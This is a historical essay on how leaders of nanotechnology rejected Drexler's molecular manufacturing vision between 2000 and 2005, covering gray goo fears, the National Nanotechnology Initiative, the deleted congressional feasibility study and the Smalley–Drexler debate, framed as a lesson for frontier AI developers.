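# How nanotechnology disowned its most ambitious vision, and what AI developers can learn from it

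## Two meanings of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of nanometers. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, roughly the size of a small molecule. Since the 1980s people have used the word for two different things. One is molecular manufacturing, the American engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by mechanically placing reactive molecules with atomic precision. The other is any work on matter at scales between about 1 and 100 nanometers, including work on sunscreen, stain-resistant trousers and computer chips. Molecular manufacturing gave the field much of its early fame, but scientists working under the broader meaning got most of the public money. Between 2000 and 2005, once Drexler's vision had begun to frighten people, the leaders of the field rejected it.

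Why they did so is still disputed. They may have been correcting a scientific error, protecting their budgets or trying to draw attention to hazards that already existed, or they may have misjudged the public. The question is now relevant to frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because they also raise money on a vision that alarms people and have to decide how to talk about it.

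### Feynman's talk

The usual history starts on December 29, 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In the printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) calculated that all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica could be written on the head of a pin. The pages would have to be shrunk by a factor of 25,000, and each dot in the printed pictures would still cover about 1,000 atoms.

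Feynman then proposed a way to build tiny machines. Workers in nuclear plants already handled radioactive material with mechanical hands that copied the movements of their own. Feynman suggested making hands a quarter of normal size, using those to build hands a quarter of their size, and so on. Each set would make ten more, so that the operator ended up with "a billion tiny factories" drilling and stamping at the same time. The material would cost almost nothing, because a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe.

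Feynman's last topic, and the one later writers remember, was whether people could one day arrange "the very atoms, all the way down". He saw nothing in physics to prevent it, provided the arrangement was chemically stable. He offered two prizes of $1,000, one for an electric motor 1/64 of an inch on a side and one for a page of text shrunk 25,000 times. He paid the motor prize in 1960 and the text prize in 1985, according to *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003).

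The talk's influence on the field's beginnings is doubtful. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, found three scientific citations of it in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. He also wrote to pioneers of the microscopes that let scientists see and move single atoms. Heinrich Rohrer replied that he and his co-inventor Gerd Binnig had not heard of the talk until other scientists had widely accepted their instrument. Don Eigler, who had read it long before he moved his first atom, said it had not influenced the technical side of his work. Toumey grants that the talk probably had some influence through conversation, especially at Caltech, which citation counts would miss. On balance, though, scientists seem to have adopted the talk as the field's origin after the fact, when a Nobel laureate's endorsement had become useful. Feynman never used the word "nanotechnology", which the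 Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined in 1974 for machining to a precision of about one nanometer.

### Drexler and the assembler

Drexler began working on the idea as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, before he knew of Feynman's talk. He had read it by the time he published. Feynman's approach was to work down from large tools to small ones, whereas Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, pointed out that living cells work up from molecules. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, assembles itself from more than 50 different protein molecules, and some bacteria swim using a rotary motor. Engineers could therefore start with proteins and copy or adapt what already existed in nature.

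Drexler's argument has three steps. Engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold into known shapes. They would then combine these proteins into machines that hold reacting molecules in position. Those machines would build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, which would not need water or mild temperatures. The obvious objection in 1981 was to the first step, since chemists could not yet predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler answered that scientists have to explain the proteins evolution has produced, but engineers can choose ones that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in a billion folded predictably, engineers would have far more designs than they could use. He was right on this point. By 1988 chemists had designed a working fold from scratch, though they still could not predict how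 natural proteins fold. The later dispute over whether assemblers could work was about the second and third steps. The paper also mentioned "opportunities and dangers" in half a sentence, without saying what the dangers were.

Drexler wrote much more about them in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for the general public. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted molecular manufacturing and tried to prepare for it. The book centers on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular-scale machine that would put atoms in place and, in early versions, could copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description at length. In that description, the assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a molecular tape, much like punched paper tape, and the pattern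 on it controls where the arm moves and when it changes tools. Conveyors bring in fuel and small groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against the unfinished product, and a chemical reaction bonds it there.

One such machine would take far too long to build anything a person could see, so it would first have to build others, and together they would make the product. Drexler illustrated this with a rocket engine that would grow in a vat in less than a day. He thought assemblers could make most things worth having, though he did not claim they could make everything, and Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in the book only in a section heading. He also expected this to happen soon. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* recounts that when Senator Al Gore asked him at a hearing in June 1992 how long it would take, he answered that 15 years "would not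 be surprising" for large-scale applications.

That year he also published *Nanosystems*, a dense textbook that grew out of a class he had taught at Stanford. It contains equations and part-by-part designs for molecular machinery, and it describes production differently from his popular 1986 book. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea of "convergent assembly" to *Nanosystems*. In this scheme, small machines make blocks, larger machines join the blocks, and still larger ones join the results. If each stage joins a thousand pieces, ten stages are enough to get from molecules to a car. The machines in such a factory can stay fixed in place and do not need to float around copying themselves. Most people who had heard of assemblers, however, pictured the swarm of self-copying machines from the 1986 book.

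### The gray goo arithmetic

Self-copying made the scheme powerful, and Drexler estimated how fast it could happen. A complete copying system would need several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. He estimated that these would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, but allowed a billion to be safe. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, so he assumed the system could place a million atoms a second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as quickly as a bacterium divides.

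Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which leaves time for 36 rounds of copying. If only the first machine made copies, there would be 36 of them at the end. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles in each round, and starting from one machine the total is

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion. The number sounds worse than it is. At a billion atoms apiece, and supposing that the atoms are mostly carbon, 69 billion machines weigh a milligram or so. But about 30 more doublings bring them to a ton, some 18 hours after the start, which agrees with Drexler's own "less than a day". Small changes in speed matter a great deal as well. Freitas and Merkle quote a later version of the design that copies itself in under 15 minutes and reaches trillions in little more than ten hours.

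Drexler set this calculation in a bottle of chemicals, and he added that the chemicals would run out long before the totals became absurd. The calculation therefore shows only how fast the machines could copy themselves, and so how little time anyone would have to react if the machines found a continuing supply of material. Whether they could find one outside the bottle depends on their design.

Gray goo is the scenario in which self-copying machines escape control and consume the living world. Drexler remarked that the machines need not be gray or gooey. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that would outcompete real ones, spread on the wind like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He concluded, in a line Freitas and Merkle quote, that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." According to Reason, fear of the physical risks had kept him silent about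 the whole idea of nanotechnology for three or four years after he first had it.

Drexler still wanted research to continue. Several routes led to assemblers and each would pay for itself, so he thought a country that held back would only leave the work to others. He wanted careful people to get there first, with safeguards ready. In *Engines of Creation* he proposed assemblers that could make only a limited range of products and could not copy themselves. Researchers would test more capable machines in tiny sealed laboratories, built to destroy their contents if anyone breached the wall. In the later design, the replicators also depend on a special chemical bath for what they need. To deal with any machines that escaped, Drexler proposed "active shields", fleets of defensive nanomachines that would patrol the environment much as an immune system patrols a body. However, limited assemblers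 and sealed laboratories guard against accidents but do little against somebody who wants a weapon, and the shields would require very advanced nanotechnology, finished before the threat arrived.

### Nanotechnology by size

Drexler was never the only person using the word "nanotechnology". Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology*, part of a 1990 debate in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, described three people using it in three ways. Howard Craighead, who ran a national fabrication laboratory at Cornell University, meant chip-making techniques applied at smaller scales. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, meant synthetic organic chemistry. Drexler replied that those fields already had names, that he had brought "nanotechnology" into general use, and that his own subject had no other name. His complaint was reasonable, but he could not stop others from using the word.

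Meanwhile, three advances had given laboratory scientists results to show. In 1981 Binnig and Rohrer, at IBM in Zurich, built the scanning tunneling microscope, which uses a fine needle and a tiny electric current to detect the height of individual atoms on a surface. In 1989 Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, also at IBM, used one to move 35 xenon atoms into place to spell "IBM". In 1985 Richard Smalley and his colleagues discovered the first of the fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. The molecule they found has 60 atoms and is shaped like a soccer ball. Carbon nanotubes, related molecules shaped like tubes, followed in 1991. Keiper writes that they are about 100 times as strong as steel at a sixth of the weight. None of this work needed an assembler or led directly to one.

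The research grouped under nanotechnology had size in common. The official US definition, as McCray (2005) reports it in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, has three parts: research at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometers, structures with novel properties due to their small size, and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. The size range has a physical basis. In a particle a few nanometers across, a large share of the atoms lie at the surface, and quantum effects that average out in bulk material become noticeable. Specks of the same semiconductor, for example, glow in different colors depending on their size. But the definition is broad. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, lists precision machining, molecular electronics, colloid chemistry and sunscreen powders among the fields it covered, most of them well established before anyone called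 them nanotechnology.

Money explains much of why they wanted a common name. During the Cold War, American scientists could justify basic research as part of the contest with the Soviet Union. Afterward, McCray writes, lawmakers wanted to hear about economic competition, and Japan's trade ministry had pledged some $225 million to nanotechnology in 1991. American work was spread across 12 agencies, which had about $115 million between them in 1997. Jones, a physicist who took part in the field and presents his account as a personal view, also describes pressures inside universities. Administrators wanted patents, colleagues in biotechnology were growing rich from spin-off companies, and journals had begun to favor working devices over tests of theory. He adds that fields with products already on sale gave credibility to fields with little but promises, and gained some of their glamour in return.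 In the updated edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler attributes the growth partly to relabeling and partly to new initiatives.

As late as 1998, the two camps could still be mistaken for one. In *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, Smith (1998) put world spending on nanotechnology above $1 billion a year and found that the United States had no formal policy for it. In his acknowledgments he thanked Smalley, Peterson and Ralph Merkle, an ally of Drexler, together as leaders of "molecular nanotechnology". Smalley had called himself a fan and given copies of Drexler's books to his university's governors.

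### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born engineer at the National Science Foundation, organized the campaign for a federal program. McCray describes him as determined to strip nanotechnology of its exaggerated claims. Social scientists call part of this task boundary work, which is what scientists say and do to mark some claims or people as outside science. It helps to settle who may speak for a subject and who may draw on its funds and reputation, so a scientist can do it sincerely and still benefit from it. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told Toumey that he had named his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the associations that "nanotechnology" had picked up from Drexler.

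The campaign also depended on framing, which means presenting a subject in a way that emphasizes some meanings, hopes and risks over others. A frame need not contain anything false. Depending on the caption, the same image of 35 xenon atoms can illustrate a feat of surface physics or the first step toward building anything.

Roco's allies distanced nanotechnology from Drexler but kept much of his framing. In April 1998 Neal Lane, soon to be President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an image McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. In March 1999 Roco presented the White House with a plan costing about $500 million, and it beat competing initiatives. In June Smalley, by then a Nobel laureate, urged Congress to "put a flag in the ground" for nanotechnology. In written testimony that year he also dismissed Drexler's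 version as a fantasy. The government's brochure for the public was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*.

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a federal research program built on the size-based definition, at Caltech on January 21, 2000. He spoke beneath an image of the Western Hemisphere made of gold atoms. Toumey quotes him reminding the audience that Feynman, a Caltech man, had wondered four decades earlier what might follow if people could "arrange the atoms, one by one, the way we want them". Clinton's goals were to make a material ten times as strong as steel, store the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and detect tumors only a few cells across. None of these goals called for an assembler, and he said some might take 20 years or more. His budget would nearly double federal spending on the field. Roco's committee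 requested $495 million in the detailed plan it published at the end of that summer.

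## How the field distanced itself from molecular manufacturing, 2000–2005

### Joy's essay and the first replies

In April 2000, less than three months after Clinton's speech, Wired published an essay by Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had spoken at Foresight events. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species", because together they could produce intelligent, molecular-scale robots that copied themselves. Joy wanted the research to stop, whereas Drexler had seen much the same danger and still wanted the work to go ahead.

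The essay drew attention around the world, partly because Joy had written it. He was a successful technologist, "nobody's Luddite" in the words of a writer in Science, who took Drexler's machines seriously and was frightened by them. The scientists who had just won a federal program could not easily dismiss him. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a study by two management scholars in Finland, traces what followed through interviews, congressional hearings, Foresight's newsletters and 262 news items in Science.

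Foresight responded in June 2000 with safety guidelines for molecular manufacturing. The central rule was that nobody should release self-copying machines into the natural environment. Most scientists ignored the guidelines. Those who thought the machines were impossible had little reason to endorse the guidelines, since doing so would have implied that the machines might work.

At first researchers also ignored Joy. By November, according to an article in Science titled "Is Nanotechnology Dangerous?", they were arguing at meetings that his fears were implausible and probably wrong. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, told the journal: "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe." Prominent researchers did have ties to Foresight. Smalley had given keynote talks at its conferences in 1995 and 1997, and the physicist Steven Chu, another Nobel laureate, had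 given one in 1998.

Smalley raised a more specific objection in September 2001, in a special issue of Scientific American on nanotechnology. He argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms, and that self-copying machines of that size could therefore never work. Other contributors to the issue also criticized Drexler. Foresight kept its audience at first, and its 2001 conference drew more than 500 people, the most it ever had.

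### Prey, the ETC Group and Prince Charles

The fear reached a mass audience in November 2002, when Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory, hunts living creatures and reproduces. Granqvist and Laurila give the first printing as 1,580,000 copies. A related article, "Could Tiny Machines Rule the World?", appeared in *Parade*, a magazine with a circulation of 36 million that came with more than 330 American newspapers.

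In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organization that monitors new technologies, published a report called "The Big Down". The group's director, Pat Mooney, had helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops. *The Smaller the Better*, a 2003 Reason article hostile to the group, quotes two demands from the report. One was that governments declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as the particles and tubes that companies were starting to sell. The other was that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed", even in a laboratory, without broad public assessment.

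The ETC Group based its concerns about nanomaterials on a review it had commissioned from the toxicologist Vyvyan Howard. He looked at 27 studies, many of them on air pollution, and concluded that fairly harmless substances can become toxic as nanoparticles because such small particles react more readily. For its concerns about molecular manufacturing, the group relied on Drexler's own account of machines copying themselves out of control. Mooney seems to have shared Drexler's estimate of the benefits as well, since in a November 2002 talk he described a technology that could end hunger and disease. Having to answer both concerns was awkward for the field's leaders, who could call the self-copying machines a fantasy but couldn't say the same of nanoparticles, which were already in sunscreen.

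In spring 2003 the British press reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. *Replicating concerns* (Hazlehurst, 2003), a comment piece published on May 7, mocked him for warning of gray goo but conceded that a growing number of influential people had concerns about emerging technologies. Granqvist and Laurila trace the prince's intervention to the ETC Group's report. By September the New York Times was explaining gray goo to its readers.

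Leading scientists responded by trying to move the discussion to risks they found more plausible, above all the toxicity of nanomaterials, and by denying that the machines were possible at all. Reason quotes Smalley as saying that robots of the kind Drexler envisioned are "simply impossible to make". Roco called them "sci fi" and said there was "common agreement among scientists that they cannot exist". He was overstating the agreement. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Smalley's university, told Congress that April that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with the idea, but that she would not call anything impossible.

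Some of the field's critics also dropped gray goo. In July 2003 Greenpeace published a report on nanotechnology that set aside catastrophic scenarios and focused on risks with more scientific support. Greenpeace's chief scientist in Britain still wanted a moratorium on nanoparticles until researchers understood their hazards.

### The hearing of April 2003

Colvin was testifying at the House Committee on Science's April 9, 2003 hearing on the effects of nanotechnology on society. The committee was considering H.R. 766, a bill to establish the NNI in law and authorize several years of spending. By then, according to Reason, the program's budget had grown from $270 million in 2000 to $774 million.

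The hearing transcript *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003) shows that the alarm had reached Congress. In their briefing paper for members, the committee's staff summarized Joy's essay and *Prey* before discussing the toxicity of nanoparticles. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman and the bill's author, said he did not share the fear of gray goo but worried that the debate itself might turn into gray goo. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, thought some of the concerns belonged to science fiction. He also warned that researchers could not simply tell the public "Trust us".

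Two of the four witnesses came from Drexler's side. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a supporter of Foresight, told the committee that giving up nanotechnology would only drive it underground. He compared self-replicating machines to computer viruses, which programmers had kept to a nuisance by continually improving their defenses. He also said self-replication was "really necessary", because machines so small could not otherwise build anything large.

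The other was Christine Peterson, Foresight's president. She began by separating the two meanings of "nanotechnology." Nanoparticles were already on the market and deserved study, she said, but they would change society far less than molecular manufacturing, which was perhaps two decades away. She showed the members designs for a molecular gear and for the tip of a molecular robot arm, and acknowledged that nobody could build either yet.

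In her written testimony, Peterson listed four dangers. Machines able to build complex objects might make too many copies of themselves, as bacteria do. Rapid change might throw people out of work. Patents on basic parts might make the products too expensive for many people. Governments or terrorists might use the technology to build new weapons or to keep whole populations under surveillance. She considered this last danger, deliberate abuse, the most serious, so even in early 2003 gray goo was not at the top of Foresight's own list. Foresight had already drafted safety rules to guard against accidents.

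Her one suggestion for the bill was that Congress add a "basic feasibility review", in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would put their technical cases to "a group of unbiased physicists". She argued that until someone settled whether molecular manufacturing could work, the country could neither fund a serious project nor properly study its consequences. She added that fear of this distant technology was spreading to present-day nanotechnology, so a review that calmed those fears would help everyone. She also said that in more than 20 years of following the subject she had seen no substantive technical argument against it, so she evidently did not count Smalley's article, published 19 months earlier.

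Colvin ran a federally funded center at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. She told the committee that *Prey* was not "science fact" but that the fear it aroused could cripple the industry. She was more concerned about materials already in use. Sunscreen, for example, might put tiny ceramic particles on people's skin, and she said that "no one knows" whether that was a cause for concern. Since money for such research was short, she wanted to spend it on near-term questions. She also pointed out that none of the NNI's stated technical goals involved self-replicating machines.

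The fourth witness, the political theorist Langdon Winner, admitted that he could not judge how likely the scenarios were. He asked for panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, to examine the technology early. He also objected to Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, because those stay inside computers, whereas nanomaterials would enter human bodies and the environment, and people might never be able to recall them.

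Granqvist and Laurila seem to overstate the case when they write that long-term risks dominated this hearing at the expense of near-term ones. Kurzweil and Peterson had a prominent platform, but Hall and Colvin both pressed the question of nanoparticles, and Peterson said she agreed with Colvin that more money was needed to study them. The two women disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing also deserved an official inquiry, and for a few months Peterson appeared to have won.

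### The deleted study

Boehlert had introduced H.R. 766 in February with a provision for outside experts to review the federal program every three years. The committee staff's summary of the bill for the April hearing listed no study of molecular manufacturing. On May 1 the committee approved the bill after adding several items, including a study of the implications of "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). The committee probably added the study of molecular manufacturing's feasibility at the same stage, three weeks after Peterson had asked for one. The House passed the bill on May 7 by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *H.R. 766 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

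The House's version called for a study of "molecular manufacturing," Drexler's term, that would identify the main scientific and technical barriers and estimate how long the work might take. That description comes from Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group sympathetic to Drexler, and appears among the reactions collected in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Rawstern, 2003). Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis early in 2004, adds that the study was to prepare a research agenda if possible.

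As enacted, section 5(b) of the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) instead requires the National Research Council to conduct a one-time study of "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices. The section does not mention barriers, timing or a research agenda.

Self-assembly is almost the opposite of using an "assembler", despite the similar names. In self-assembly, molecules mixed under the right conditions arrange themselves into an ordered structure, without a machine to put them in place. Chemists and biologists already knew that this worked. The cover of the NNI's report on a workshop it held that December showed proteins that had assembled themselves into a double ring 17 nanometers across.

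Commentators with no particular loyalty to Drexler were baffled. Paul Holister, a nanotechnology analyst, compared the new study to asking whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. At first he assumed that politicians had confused two similar terms. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who was friendlier to Drexler, hoped that officials would read the phrase broadly. Howard Lovy, a journalist who covered the nanotechnology business, told supporters of molecular manufacturing that they had reason to celebrate, but took it back a week later.

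Congress added to the confusion by keeping self-replicating machines in the law. Section 5(c) ordered a second study, on the responsible development of nanotechnology, whose first two listed topics are "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and the release of such machines into nature. The list also includes the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. So the National Research Council had to consider what rules self-replicating machines might need, but not whether anyone could build them.

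The change came late and with little public explanation. The Senate had its own bill, S. 189, and the Commerce Committee, under John McCain, sent it to the full Senate on September 15. Negotiators from the two chambers then spent about two months working out a compromise, according to Semiconductor Digest's *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature* (2003). Senators Ron Wyden and George Allen offered the agreed text on November 18, and the Senate passed it that day. The House passed it on November 20, and President George W. Bush signed it on December 3. The law authorized nearly $3.7 billion over four years.

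On the day the House dropped its own study, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas told his colleagues that the country was moving from "an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Keiper quotes the remark to support his claim that lawmakers were funding Drexler's vision rather than ordinary products such as stain-resistant trousers. One speech does not show what several hundred members had in mind, but Burgess, at least, seems to have been unaware that anyone had ruled the subject out.

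### What the NanoBusiness Alliance said and did

Suspicion fell on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for mainstream nanotechnology companies and one of the bill's main backers, in large part because of its own statements. In a newsletter celebrating the law, the Alliance noted with approval that the bill, unlike earlier drafts, "does not develop an elaborate feasibility study of Drexler style molecular manufacturing". It also thanked supporters and said they deserved a place in the history books.

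James Pethokoukis of U.S. News & World Report asked Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's executive director, about the new wording. Modzelewski agreed that everyone already knew self-assembly was possible, and said the study would look at "to what extent" it was possible. He said some aspects of molecular manufacturing might come up, but "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it". He added that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

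When critics blamed the Alliance for the change, Modzelewski wrote that bloggers and "Drexlerians" had invented a fantasy in which "some devious cabal" had pulled the research from the bill. He was ruder in e-mails to Reynolds in January and February 2004, comparing Reynolds's concerns to a drunk's belief that bugs are crawling under his skin. He told Reynolds that he did not regard the Foresight camp as part of the environmental debate, and described himself as a specialist in political damage control.

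His colleague Nathan Tinker, the Alliance's executive vice president, had already given Lovy a more straightforward account. Tinker said the group's leaders went to McCain's staff in the fall of 2003 and complained about a "troublesome section" of the House bill, which he described as a feasibility study on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating nanoscale machines. They argued that the government should concentrate on areas with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so" and a better return on investment. Keiper reports more bluntly that an Alliance official had "admitted to a reporter" that the group approached McCain's staff to have the study removed.

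Both accounts probably come from a single conversation, since Keiper's unnamed official and reporter match Tinker and Lovy exactly. That conversation is still good evidence that the lobbying took place, because Tinker was speaking for the organization that did it and had no obvious reason to make it up. The timing also fits, since the House and Senate were negotiating that fall, and McCain's committee was the natural one to lobby.

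It is less certain that the lobbying caused the change. Neither Tinker nor Keiper says who wrote the words "molecular self-assembly", or what McCain's staff did after the meeting. Wyden and Allen put forward the final text, and other people may also have wanted the study removed. The wording seems unlikely to have been an innocent drafting mistake, because the Alliance immediately understood its effect and celebrated it. The most reasonable conclusion is that the Alliance got the removal it asked for, and that its request probably helped.

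The Alliance's stated reasons also differ. Modzelewski said the science was illegitimate, whereas Tinker said the payoff was too distant. Someone can believe both, but only Modzelewski's reason requires a judgment about chemistry, which the House had wanted the National Research Council to make.

### The first week of December

On December 1, 2003, the same week Bush signed the Act, Chemical and Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, ran an exchange between Drexler and Smalley as its cover story. Drexler had been seeking an exchange for months. Smalley had ignored his first open letter, which appeared on Kurzweil's website, but a second, on Foresight's website, led to the one in the magazine.

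Smalley acknowledged in the exchange that Drexler had inspired his interest in the field. He repeated that the machines could not work, and ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children" with a monster he had invented. Keiper thought the two men were talking past each other and that the exchange settled nothing. Drexler hoped the exchange might be a "tipping point", and Peterson took the cover story as a sign that molecular manufacturing was going mainstream. Granqvist and Laurila instead saw it as a sign that scientists were marginalizing Drexler's camp, and the events of the next few days support their reading better than Peterson's.

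On December 3 the NNI opened a three-day workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology at the National Science Foundation in Arlington, Virginia. Its official report, which Roco edited with the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, appeared in 2005 under the name of the NSET Subcommittee, the interagency body that coordinates the NNI. The participants were experts from industry, government and universities, including engineers, economists and philosophers. They divided into ten groups on subjects such as productivity, national security, ethics and future social scenarios.

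Granqvist and Laurila report that no futurists attended, eight months after Peterson and Kurzweil had made up half the panel at the House hearing. They do not say whether the organizers turned futurists away or never invited them, so the absence does not prove a deliberate exclusion. According to the executive summary, almost all the participants recommended research on the possible risks of exposure to nanoparticles. They also asked for better scientific training and more public involvement. The summary does not mention molecular manufacturing or self-replicating machines, though Congress had just put those machines first on its list for study.

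### Foresight changes its message

By this time Foresight was in a weak position. It had received no government money under the NNI, and its members recognized that this damaged its standing. It also had trouble keeping a distinct name for its work. As early as 1998 Peterson had complained that "wannabes looking for funding" had taken over the term "nanotechnology", which forced her side to switch to "molecular nanotechnology" and then "molecular manufacturing". She expected that they would have to keep changing terms. Some people outside the institute thought it was making matters worse. One of Lovy's sources, quoted on Foresight's own website, said that the more Foresight and its allies attacked their opponents in public, the less willing business leaders would be to include them in discussions.

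In the newsletter of January 15, 2004, six weeks after the signing, Peterson wrote that a balanced discussion needed more emphasis on the benefits of molecular manufacturing, and that "close watchers of our message may notice a shift" in that direction. According to Granqvist and Laurila, she and Drexler both argued that the institute had to play down self-replication if it wanted people to take it seriously. Later that year Drexler and Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines.

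This was partly a return to an older position. Drexler had already done without the swarm in his 1992 textbook, so he did not have to abandon his technical work. But the emphasis did change. Nine months before Peterson's announcement, Kurzweil had sat beside her and told Congress that self-replication was necessary. Granqvist and Laurila attribute the institute's shift more to heavy criticism from scientists and the institute's wish for research money and a role in policy than to any new discovery about the machines.

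In October 2005 the institute relaunched itself as the "New Foresight". It added short- and medium-term applications to its long-term interests, which brought it closer to what the NNI was funding. Its leaders insisted they were "staying true to the original goals" and only putting them in a new context. The new mission statement, "To ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", did not mention molecular manufacturing.

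## The case that scientists were correcting an error

The scientists who rejected molecular manufacturing said that it could not work. If they were right, they had a duty to say so in public, because Drexler's allies were asking Congress to prepare for chemically impossible machines, and the idea was scaring people, including some of the roughly 700 middle and high school students Smalley spoke to in the Houston area in the fall of 2003. Hundreds of the students had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and Smalley read the top 30. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about what would happen as the machines spread. Smalley told this story in the last of the four letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), just before accusing Drexler of scaring children.

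His technical objection predated the alarm. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 interview, a scientist who was apparently Smalley said he often talked about two problems, "fat fingers and sticky fingers." Joy's essay appeared three years later, so the objection probably did not come from fear of a public backlash.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), Smalley asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". According to the long extracts that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, Smalley reasoned that a bond is sensitive to the position and identity of every atom nearby, so a robot arm that inserts one new atom also disturbs the neighbors. He concluded that the robot would have to control all of these atoms at once, with a separate arm for each. But the reaction region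 is only about a nanometer on a side, and the arms are made of atoms, so they cannot be thin enough to fit. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which the arm's own atoms bond to the atom it is carrying, so that it often cannot let go in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. His assemblers would position whole molecules and leave the rest to ordinary chemistry. Because atoms are sticky, those in a molecule hold on to their neighbors, and nothing else has to hold them. Enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) and ribosomes guide chemical reactions precisely without gripping each atom.

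Drexler was right about the fat fingers. A chemist mixing a reaction in a flask gets a predictable product without controlling any atom individually, because the atoms settle into low-energy arrangements by themselves. Stickiness is a real problem, but a designer can work on it. When a tool pulls back from a surface, the weaker bond usually breaks, so the load has to bond more strongly to the surface than to the tool. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a rebuttal of Smalley, describes a 1998 calculation of this kind by Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle. Their tool, which was still only a calculation in 2003, would insert a carbon atom into a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, twist by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding the carbon to the tool, and pull away to break the other.

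### Enzymes and water

Smalley took Drexler's reply as agreement that single-atom fingers were impossible. He argued that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, since each block has several atoms to control. If an assembler used something like an enzyme, he asked, where would it get one, and how would it detect damage to it? He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and that biology has never made a silicon crystal or steel. He concluded that an assembler that worked in water could make little beyond the materials of living things, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

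Drexler chose the dry option, the fixed factory from *Nanosystems*. Its conveyors and positioning devices would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart. He expected such devices to carry out millions of reactions a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or a different target.

Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Two molecules react correctly only if all their atoms move along a particular path, and a robot arm controls very little of that motion. Ten atoms, for example, have 30 coordinates, but an arm holding a rigid object can set only six, three for its position and three for its orientation. Pushing molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had seen no convincing argument that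 more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Better control would require a tool much like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in.

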